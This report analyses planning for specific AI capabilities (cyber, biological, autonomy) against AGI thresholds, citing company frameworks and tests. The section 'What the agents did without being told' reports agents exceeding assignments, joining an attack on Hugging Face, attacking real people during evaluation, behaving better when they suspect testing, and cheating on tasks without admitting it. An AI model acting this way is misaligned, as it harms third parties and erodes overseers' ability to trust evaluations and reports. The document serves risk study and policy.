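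Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons is the closest to the hospital example. It describes a team with, for instance, millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading programs. The obstacle is scarce expertise, because with only the best AI models of 2023, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold if it can take that specialist's place in work that could lead to a disaster at least comparable to COVID-19. Someone who disputes a finding can therefore say whether they disagree about the team, the specialist or the 2023 baseline.

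Even this threshold took some rewriting. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) revised it to match the threat it was worried about more closely.

The companies differ most on cyberattacks. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no cyber threshold, so the same model could trigger a formal response at OpenAI and none under Anthropic's table. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's High threshold is vague and depends on "automating" attacks, when AI could give human hackers an enormous boost well before it replaced them. The objection is good because the gang in the hospital example would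 be dangerous long before it could leave the model to work alone.

For AI R&D, Anthropic explains what doubling the pace of progress would mean. If developers use three times as much computing power in a normal year and their methods become three times as efficient, effective computing power grows ninefold. Two such years give an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), so doubling the pace would mean achieving roughly that in one year. Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this, because researchers need other things too. The 81-fold figure is much easier to check than "AI that improves itself", though someone still has to judge whether AI caused the acceleration.

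The links to tests and responses are weaker. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Google describes "early warning evaluations" and sets alert levels below its main thresholds, as the planners do in the hospital example. It also tests models with the tools and extra computing that real users would probably give them.

Anthropic lists its own planned responses separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. For a model that can help with novel weapons, it promises protections at least as strong as its existing ones. It also recommends that developers make a strong argument that the model won't significantly raise the risk of catastrophe, but it doesn't commit to doing so alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that an earlier version of the policy presented some of these recommendations as Anthropic's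 own promises. Anthropic argues that if it stopped while less careful competitors continued, the world could become less safe. That may be right, but planners can't assume that a recommendation will be followed.

### A threshold triggers a response

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent, and said it would work with government agencies to test it.

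OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on September 1 that the model had reached the threshold. The company released the model two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber functions.

OpenAI was right to act while it was still uncertain, because waiting for proof could have left a dangerous model under weak controls for weeks. It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own framework, which requires it to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on August 18 that many Astra workloads were still paused, while some training and testing continued under the new controls. That complied with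 the framework if the new controls were already adequate, but OpenAI made that judgment itself.

The threshold wasn't the only reason for the slowdown. OpenAI linked its two-week pause in some training to the Hugging Face attack, a real incident rather than a test result. OpenAI now plans to revise the framework to more fully cover training as well as release.

### What governments have built

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute both test advanced models for specific capabilities. The American center's remit specifically includes cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The British institute has graded cyber tasks by how much experience a person would need to do them, from beginner to expert. This kind of scale helps planners compare a model with the people a gang or an army would otherwise have to hire.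 But both bodies began as testers rather than regulators, so other officials have to decide how to respond to a bad result.

The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) gives the Pentagon a different task. It creates a team, led by the department's chief digital and AI officer, to write a common method for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses or might buy. The law set these deadlines:

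- June 1, 2026, for creating the team
- January 1, 2027, for naming organizations to lead on particular uses of AI
- June 1, 2027, for finishing the method
- January 1, 2028, for assessing every major AI system already in use

A "major" system has at least 500 Pentagon users a year, supports military operations or other department functions, and is tied to an important information system. Systems used only for research don't count. The team must match its scrutiny to the risk of the intended use, so a model that helps plan air strikes should face harder tests than one that schedules meetings.

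This is sensible procurement, but it concerns the Pentagon's own tools, so it is closer to Davis's kind of planning than to the threat chain. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists similar neighboring provisions on securing the AI systems the Pentagon uses and on building isolated environments where staff can experiment with AI. Neither section 1533 nor section 1535, which created the committee on future AI, sets a level of AI ability at which anyone must respond to a threat.

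The trigger in the European Union's AI Act is clear but not specific to any threat. The act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes that a model has them if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, though the developer can argue otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

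Counting operations is much easier than running a trial with teams of hackers, but the count doesn't show who might use the model or what they might do with it. A cutoff based on the count could miss a small model trained for hacking and include a large one that writes excellent poetry. Despite its name, the category is closer to the idea of a frontier model than to a capability threshold.

### Specific terms need definitions too

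Replacing "AGI" with "uplift" helps only if uplift is defined. Uplift is how much better someone performs a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise have. A usable claim about uplift therefore has to specify the person, the task, the tools for comparison and the measure of success.

The measured increase in danger can depend heavily on what the new model is compared with. In the hospital example, suppose 10 percent of ordinary teams succeed with the tools of 2023, 45 percent with a model that anyone can already download for free, and 50 percent with a new model. The new model makes success five times as likely as it was in 2023, but adds only five percentage points over the free model. A health ministry deciding how much to spend on defenses needs the comparison with 2023, because it shows how much the danger has grown since then. An official deciding whether to restrict the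 new model also needs the comparison with the free model, because gangs would still have that one.

The companies measure risk against different baselines. OpenAI compares the help its models give with biological weapons to the help available from the tools of 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares its models to the best AI of 2023. Google compares misuse with a world without generative AI, and also considers what other public models can do when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. None of these baselines is wrong, but a planner comparing the three companies' findings could easily mistake a difference in baselines for a difference in danger.

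Measured uplift also depends on who uses the model and what the test counts. A beginner may gain little from a model because they can't tell when it is wrong, while an expert spots the error and moves on. If AI lets a specialist break into a hospital's network in one day instead of seven, a test that only counts successes within a week will show no uplift, even though the specialist could attack seven times as many hospitals in that time.

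"Autonomous" is even more ambiguous, because soldiers and software developers use it differently. Pentagon policy defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles can meet this definition even if it can do nothing else. Software developers usually call an agent autonomous if it can carry out a long series of steps alone. Such an agent might spend all day repairing a program, a task that involves no targets.

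OpenAI found that "model autonomy" was too broad even for software, so it split the category into three. AI self-improvement is the ability to speed up AI research. "Long-range autonomy" is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. "Autonomous replication and adaptation" is a system's ability to copy itself, gather resources, resist shutdown and break the law in ways that add up to severe harm. OpenAI tracks self-improvement most closely and is still studying the other two.

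These categories need different responses. A commander can limit where an autonomous weapon operates and what it may fire at. Lawfare reports that section 1061 of the same defense act gives Congress more oversight of such weapons, including of the Pentagon's legal analysis. Neither measure would do much about a model copying itself onto rented servers. That threat calls for secure data centers and cloud companies that check who their customers are.

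Even careful thresholds can be somewhat vague. OpenAI doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" in its Critical threshold, or how strong a system's defenses must be to count as "hardened". An agency could settle this by listing 20 systems and requiring working attacks on 12 of them. People might call the numbers arbitrary, but they could apply the test without agreeing on what intelligence is.

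### What planners gain

The main advantage of planning by specific capabilities is that claims about them can be tested and shown to be wrong. There was no agreed test for whether Astra was AGI, but OpenAI had published two conditions for the Critical cyber threshold in advance, so testers could look for evidence of either. Outsiders still had to take much of that evidence on trust, but a government with access to the model could check it.

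Separate triggers also let officials respond to one danger without assessing the others. OpenAI could restrict Astra's hacking functions without deciding whether the model could design a virus or run a company. A single AGI trigger would have forced officials to wait until they had assessed the whole system, or to start every emergency plan because of one strong ability.

Planners have to make clear who is responsible for what, because the companies' frameworks mostly assign duties to the companies. Google, for instance, aims to share information with the authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety. But a company can't order a health ministry to buy backup systems. A national plan has to specify which official receives the warning, how much money that official can spend and the deadline for acting.

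People who disagree about AGI can also agree on much of this work. *Preparedness Framework* opens with OpenAI's mission to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, yet none of its thresholds depends on the term. An official who expects AGI within two years and one who thinks the idea is nonsense could both sign the hospital plan. They might disagree about when a model will raise ordinary teams' success rate to 50 percent, but the next trial would give evidence of who was closer.

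## What has tracking cyber, biological and autonomous capabilities shown?

On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that two OpenAI models had broken into the most secure practice network it has built. Capability-specific planning has the most evidence so far on cyber offense. There is less evidence on biological weapons and autonomous operation, and some of it is harder to interpret.

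### Breaking into practice networks

Testers measure hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to attack. One of AISI's older ranges, "The Last Ones", imitates a small company with weak defenses. It has about 20 machines and a 32-step path to the goal, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish. The model starts with a foothold inside the network, so the range doesn't test whether it could break in.

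In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete this range, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). A later version of the same model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and, in 3 of 10 attempts, completed another range that no model had solved before. AISI noted that capabilities can jump without a new model release. A planner who ordered tests only when a company released a new model would have missed this improvement.

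AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range called Zero Energy. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path planted for models to find, and it followed many of the practices that security experts recommend.

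OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. AISI tested both, along with an older OpenAI model:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in a row don't prove that a model never fails, since a model with a true success rate of 78 percent would do the same about one time in 20. But the change from no successes to nearly constant success is far too large to be luck. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last a lot longer. AISI also said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models had reached the company's Critical threshold for cyber capability, which gives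 outsiders evidence beyond OpenAI's own assessment.

The result has important limits. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI also turned off the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would have a harder time. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, and an attacker can ask more than once.

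A model that beats AISI's hardest range every time can still fail at the most difficult hacking problems. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compared GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges involving real software and hardware. The success rate on easy challenges rose from 14 percent for Sol to 63 percent for Astra. It rose from 15 to 30 percent on medium challenges and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the "Elite" category. Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so how hard a challenge is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model.

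None of these tests measures uplift, because no people took part as attackers. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a trial that AISI commissioned, 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges, half of them with AI tools. That is the right design for measuring uplift, but the trial ended in January 2026, months before the models that solved Zero Energy came out, so planners need a new one. Uplift may also matter less as models improve, because someone who can hand the whole attack to a model for $168 needs little hacking skill.

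### Models that anyone can download

OpenAI can monitor Astra's users because the model runs on computers the company controls. But the developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can then run the model privately, and the developer can't recall it.

In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models and step 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking.

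The two institutes also tested whether models could exploit 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most severe exploits let an attacker run any code on the victim's machine. The best models achieved this for about 20 of the flaws, and K3 for none.

The averages make K3 look safer than it was. It completed "The Last Ones" in one of its ten attempts. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, an attacker has about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On a real network, the failed attempts might alert the defenders. The range imposes no penalty for setting off alarms, so the test doesn't measure how much difference that would make.

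Moonshot released K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. The company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the free model would be less useful to criminals. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports scores from Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. K3 had solved 33.3 percent of the tasks, the released K3.1 Pro solved 81 percent, and a version trained on the uncut data solved 90.5 percent.

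Moonshot trained the model both with and without the material, which makes this comparison unusually useful. Removing the material lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, while everything else that had changed since K3 raised it by about 57. The filter offset only a sixth of the gain, probably because a model that gets much better at programming in general also gets better at finding flaws in programs. A government considering whether to require such filters can conclude that they help a little but don't come close to keeping a new model at the level of the old one. They help even less if attackers can use another model, such as DeepSeek's free V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7 percent on the same test.

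Officials can also estimate how long defenders have before open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones. In AISI's internal tests in 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind at cyber tasks. The gap later narrowed to about four months, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI cautions that this estimate covers progress only up to February 2026, and that open-weight models may not match later jumps as quickly.

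Even a rough figure like this helps a hospital decide how quickly to replace vulnerable software. If an ability moves from a restricted model to a free one in four months, taking a year is too slow. The hospital could not have learned how fast to work from an announcement that Astra was AGI.

### Biology at the bench and on the computer

The best evidence about novices in a real laboratory comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 people to work with or without AI models. Those without could still use the internet. The two groups were similarly inexperienced, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 out of 30 on a scale of laboratory experience. Everyone attempted tasks that together resembled the laboratory work of producing a virus.

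Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 percent), and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences weren't significant either.

Novices gained much more when the work was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), they answered biology questions and wrote code, and AI raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about three and a half times. On many tests, novices with AI came close to human experts or beat them. The one exception was a set of long written questions about virology, where the two groups did about equally well.

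The two results are consistent if hands-on skill was the main obstacle in 2025. A chatbot can explain a procedure well and still not notice that someone is holding a pipette badly. The studies also used different tasks and measures of success, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the company's lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which concerns known weapons. In November it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns novel ones. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), agreed with the second judgment but doubted that this kind of test would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability.

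A careful trial found no significant effect, but Anthropic's decision to apply the lower threshold a year later can still be reasonable.

Hong and colleagues' trial used models from mid-2025, more than a year before Opus 5.5 came out. Its participants were novices, whereas Anthropic's lower threshold concerns people with basic technical training, who may be better at acting on a model's advice and spotting its mistakes.

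The trial was also too small to rule out an important effect on such a rare outcome. Even if AI doubled people's chance of finishing, from 6.6 to about 13 percent, a trial with fewer than 80 people in each group would usually fail to find a statistically significant difference.

Most importantly, Hong and colleagues asked whether the data showed that AI helped, whereas the company, in deciding on safeguards, had to ask whether it could rule out dangerous help and what would happen if it guessed wrong. A blood bank throws away a donation after an ambiguous infection test, even though the donor is probably healthy, because infecting a patient is much worse than losing one bag. Similarly, missing safeguards could contribute to a mass killing, which is much worse than annoying some biologists with unnecessary ones.

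But when a company applies a threshold because it can't rule out danger, planners can't tell from that decision how likely the danger is. Anthropic's treatment of Opus 5.5 isn't proof that people with basic training can now make weapons, though the 2025 trial doesn't prove that they can't, either.

The studies can help a health ministry decide where to spend money. AI had already removed part of the knowledge barrier, but in 2025 most novices still failed in the laboratory. These results favor physical controls, such as checks on who orders synthetic DNA, and another laboratory trial using current models. A judgment about whether AI had reached AGI wouldn't identify the knowledge or laboratory barrier. It could also mislead the ministry, because a Claude model helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in the same month that Anthropic judged Mythos 5.2 to be below the threshold for novel weapons.

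### How long a task can AI finish alone?

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of autonomous work. METR records how long human experts take to complete a range of tasks, mostly in software. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

An invented model might produce this curve:

| Time a human expert needs | Model's success rate |
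|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94 percent |
| 1 hour | 80 percent |
| 4 hours | 50 percent |
| 16 hours | 20 percent |

This model has an 80 percent chance of completing a task that takes a person one hour, a 50 percent chance at four hours and a 20 percent chance at 16 hours. Its time horizon is therefore four hours at 50 percent reliability, or one hour at 80 percent. The model's own running time can be very different. It might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes, or run for two days and fail.

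In May 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Mythos could complete, with 80 percent reliability, tasks that take human experts 3.1 hours. Developers have released stronger models since, so this estimate probably understates what AI could do by December.

An 80 percent success rate, though impressive on a test, is poor for many jobs. If a project has five such tasks in a row and nobody corrects mistakes, the model will succeed at all five only about a third of the time. That matters less to an attacker who can start again than to an air force relying on AI to plan maintenance. The horizon also depends on the kind of work. Success at a three-hour programming task, with a clear goal and a result that software can check, is a weak guide to success at a three-hour negotiation with a supplier.

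AISI calculates a separate horizon for cyber tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, a one-hour horizon would grow to just under three hours at the slower rate and almost six at the faster one. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above even the faster trend. AISI said it couldn't yet tell whether they were a one-time jump or the start of a steeper trend.

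An agency that uses AI agents could use the horizon to decide how often people should check their work. If an agent can finish three hours of expert work before anyone looks, a lot could go wrong between daily reviews. Officials would need to know the horizon whether or not anyone called the agent AGI.

### What the agents did without being told

An AI system's ability to work alone is different from a tendency to do things nobody asked for. In July 2026, two organizations learned about that tendency from their own tests.

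The attack on Hugging Face grew out of a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The trouble had started in the spring, when a group of models began working together to cheat. OpenAI staff didn't notice for weeks, according to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026).

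OpenAI said that Astra, the model that triggered its Critical response for cyber capabilities in August, was not involved in the attack, which is the company's most serious known incident. A model can cause an incident without being the most capable one available.

During an AISI cyber test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, agents in a small number of runs took sustained action against real people, which was outside their assignment. The institute said no harm resulted. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the agents had internet access to imitate the tools a real attacker would have. In elicitation, testers learn more about an attacker's abilities by giving a model realistic tools, but those tools can also do real damage.

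The institute later replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. When asked separately, however, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful, so it could apparently recognize the harm and still attack. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they might behave worse when they think they are not.

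Telling GPT-6 Astra not to use the internet made it about thirty times less likely to go beyond its assignment in simulated tests that AISI ran. The model went beyond its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they forbade it, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. But companies run agents on a very large scale, and a rate of 0.4 percent would still mean 4,000 violations in a million runs.

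These results look like a change from the institute's earlier findings. In a report on about two years of tests that began in late 2023, AISI found early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, but only in controlled experiments. None of the models it tested had shown harmful or spontaneous behavior, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The change could partly reflect differences in the tests, since newer agents have more tools and freedom. Whatever the cause, someone deciding how much access to give an agent can no longer rely on the earlier findings for reassurance.

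Cheating can also distort capability scores. AISI checked five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks and found that all five cheated, and most didn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). If a model finds the answer to a hacking problem instead of solving it, its score overstates how well it can hack, although finding a hidden answer may also be a worrying skill.

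### Test results and real harm

Progress became visible soonest in cyber. In April, frontier models had only begun to complete a weakly defended cyber range, but by November one model solved a much harder range on every attempt. The length of software tasks that models could complete also grew quickly. In biology, AI made a large difference to answers given on a computer but no significant difference to laboratory work. Comparing its effect on laboratory work in 2025 and late 2026 would require another laboratory trial.

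The link between test results and harm also varied. In November 2026, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned that Britain could soon face an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents. But according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more flaws, though they had seen a surge in repairs. Developers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. Defenders may have got the best models first, or attackers may already have been using AI without being noticed.

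The gap between test results and actual harm should give planners little reassurance. The NCSC expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals, so the same gangs could attack many more targets.

In the Hugging Face attack, the harm happened during the test itself, and no criminal had to obtain the model. A plan that assumes a malicious person will use a model to harm a victim leaves out this possibility, because the people in charge of the model were trying to evaluate it safely.

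### Did any result change what a government did?

The clearest case is the NCSC's response to Zero Energy. On the day AISI announced the result, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) and told organizations to reassess their risk. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC advised them to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security fixes within hours.

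The NCSC had already issued international alerts after the jump in cyber ability in April. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had also warned that AI would transform cyber attack and defense within months.

Governments also changed some of their own work. AISI's engineers spent two weeks using frontier models to look for faults in a copy of the institute's research platform, and fixed several real ones. After its incident in July, the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By October 1 it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and resumed most of its work. In the United States, Cybersecurity Dive reported that CAISI had arranged to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI for cybersecurity risks before release. This gives officials earlier information but doesn't commit them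 to a response.

No government in these cases set a level of ability in advance and then took a promised action when a model reached it. British officials issued their alerts after looking at new results and deciding they were serious. OpenAI did have a written threshold, and its response to Astra was much more concrete, as it paused work and limited access. But the threshold was the company's own and applied only to its models.

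Two governments jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking ability shortly before its weights became public. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and that it was well behind the best American models, which was a good reason not to be alarmed. But their published assessment didn't specify what score would have been too high for a model with public weights, or what either government would have done about such a score.

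## What can capability-specific planning miss?

Suppose Britain and the United States had agreed in advance on the hacking score at which they would consider an open-weight model like Kimi K3 too dangerous. They would still have been watching only the abilities they had chosen to test. Planning around a list of dangers can fail even if every item has a good test and a firm response, because dangers may not be separate, known and measurable.

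### Abilities that rise together

Planners who give each capability to a different agency can easily assume that the capabilities will arrive at different times. Suppose AI has a 10 percent chance of crossing each of three thresholds next year, for hacking, biological weapons and autonomous operation. If the three are unrelated, the chance of crossing all of them is 0.1 percent, and a government could reasonably rely on one emergency team. If a single improvement drives all three, the chance could be as high as 10 percent.

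Abilities probably improve together, because the same training produces them. A model that gets better at long chains of reasoning will tend to get better at fixing programs and answering questions about biology. That is probably why Kimi K3.1 Pro got much better at hacking even though Moonshot had filtered its training data.

Researchers look for a common cause by comparing many models on many tests. Suppose three models get these invented scores:

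| Model | Coding | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 5 |
| B | 50 | 55 | 20 |
| C | 70 | 70 | 35 |

Hacking lags well behind the other skills, so the models are jagged. But the scores rise together, by 20 points in coding and 15 in each of the others. If a fourth model scored 90 in coding, a reader could predict that it would score 85 in biology and 50 in hacking. Statisticians call a single quantity underlying many scores a general factor. Real scores never fit this neatly, so researchers calculate how much of the variation one factor accounts for. It would account for about 10 percent across ten unrelated tests and 100 percent across ten perfectly correlated ones.

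In real models, one factor explains most of the variation in scores on benchmarks, or standard tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) compared 156 language models on ten benchmarks and found that this factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) put the figure at 79.4 percent for a more recent set of frontier models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each model a single capability score and finds that it predicts results on individual benchmarks well. *AI Cartography* (2026) calls the opposite view, that each benchmark measures an unrelated ability, the "naive assumption of many leaderboards". A government makes much the same assumption if each agency prepares for its own threshold on its own schedule.

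A general factor doesn't prove that one thing inside the models is improving. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. Similarly, newer and larger models beat older ones at almost everything, so the factor may partly reflect how new and large a model is. This is only a mild problem for planners, who can still reasonably expect next year's models to be better at almost everything.

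The choice of tests is a more serious problem. The paper on 156 models acknowledges that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing. These benchmarks consist largely of questions a model can answer on a computer, so they can't show whether laboratory skill improves along with the skills they do test.

There is also some evidence of separate abilities. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found a general factor too, but almost no relationship between writing code and answering hard general-knowledge questions (a correlation of 0.04, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one). Its method accepted comparisons based on as few as five models, so that figure could be due to chance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* cites an analysis that found a second factor, "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. A planner who relied on that weakness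 would be wrong if later Claude models became strong at mathematics.

Planners can deal with much of this while keeping their list of capabilities. Whenever the score on one test jumps, testers can rerun all the others, and ministries can rehearse for two emergencies at once. But planners can't replace the separate tests with one general score. In November 2026, one frontier model solved AISI's hardest cyber range on every attempt, while Anthropic judged that another had not reached its threshold for novel biological weapons.

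### Dangers that nobody listed

A planner can list only the harms that someone has thought of. OpenAI, for instance, tracks a capability most closely only if it could plausibly cause severe harm. AI's progress in mathematics is a good test of such a rule, because it was enormous in 2026 and surprised people who follow the field closely.

In January the mathematician Daniel Litt put AI at "about the level of a contest problem", but that view was obsolete by May, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* (2026). In October OpenAI published results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given a model. The model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 percent, according to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026). By December, djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) judged frontier models superhuman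 at solving open mathematical problems, a few years after people had mocked such models because they couldn't reliably multiply numbers.

A security watch list would probably have left out pure mathematics, which seems reasonable at first because a theorem about prime numbers does no direct harm. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's mathematical results, though he expected some eventually (Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*).

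But encryption depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, so a better mathematician may also be a better codebreaker. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two new attacks found with Claude Mythos Preview. One weakens HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which let a browser check that a website is genuine. The attack cuts the effort needed to break HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years before Claude found the attack, which took about 60 hours of work and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher guiding Claude was not an expert in that kind of cryptography.

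The other attack is on a weakened version of AES, the standard cipher that protects most internet traffic. The full cipher scrambles data in ten rounds, and Claude made the best attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. Neither attack threatened any system in use, because HAWK was only a candidate and the AES attack is still far too slow to carry out.

On November 30 Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two newer encryption standards. Independent cryptographers noted that the attack would need far more computing power than existing ones, which are already impractical (Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). Two days later US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that these posed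 no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*). The NSA told the operators of the most sensitive government systems to replace their encryption faster. Outside experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

A good watch list would surely have had a heading that covered codebreaking, which is part of the NSA's job. The weakness was in the tests under that heading. AISI's cyber ranges measure whether a model can break into a network, and the browser tests measure whether it can exploit a programmer's mistake. Neither measures whether a model can find a flaw in the mathematics of a cipher, which would affect even programs that use the cipher correctly. CryptanalysisBench, a codebreaking test with 191 tasks described in *Measuring LLMs' Ability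 to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026), appeared only in July, together with Anthropic's results. Five models each broke 65 to 86 percent of the methods with known practical weaknesses, and between 6 and 12 full-strength methods with no known practical attack.

The omission matters more because changing encryption takes years. President Trump's June 2026 order gives agencies until 2030 to protect their most important systems' encryption keys and until 2035 to finish the change. The NSA says adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later. A trigger that goes off when AI breaks a major cipher would therefore be years late. Progress in pure mathematics may deserve a place on the list as an early warning sign for cryptography.

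Someone defending the list can point out that governments were already preparing for this harm from a different cause. They had been replacing old encryption because future quantum computers could break it, and much of that work also helps against AI. However, Anthropic said its November finding lowered its long-term confidence in a family of mathematics that the replacements use. The NSA kept the replacement standards but also recommended "cryptographic agility", which means building systems so that operators can quickly swap one method for another, and which helps no matter which method fails or who breaks it.

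Planning around AGI would have worked no better here, because the definition of AGI doesn't mention cryptography. An official told to prepare for a machine as capable as a person would still have had to work out that encryption was at risk.

### Moderate skills and large numbers

Some dangers don't require a model to be outstanding at anything. In the hospital plan, even the alert required a 30 percent success rate. Suppose an attack has five steps: choosing a target, getting in, spreading through the network, locking the files and collecting the ransom. A model that succeeds at each step 60 percent of the time will complete all five only about 8 percent of the time, which is too low to set off the alert.

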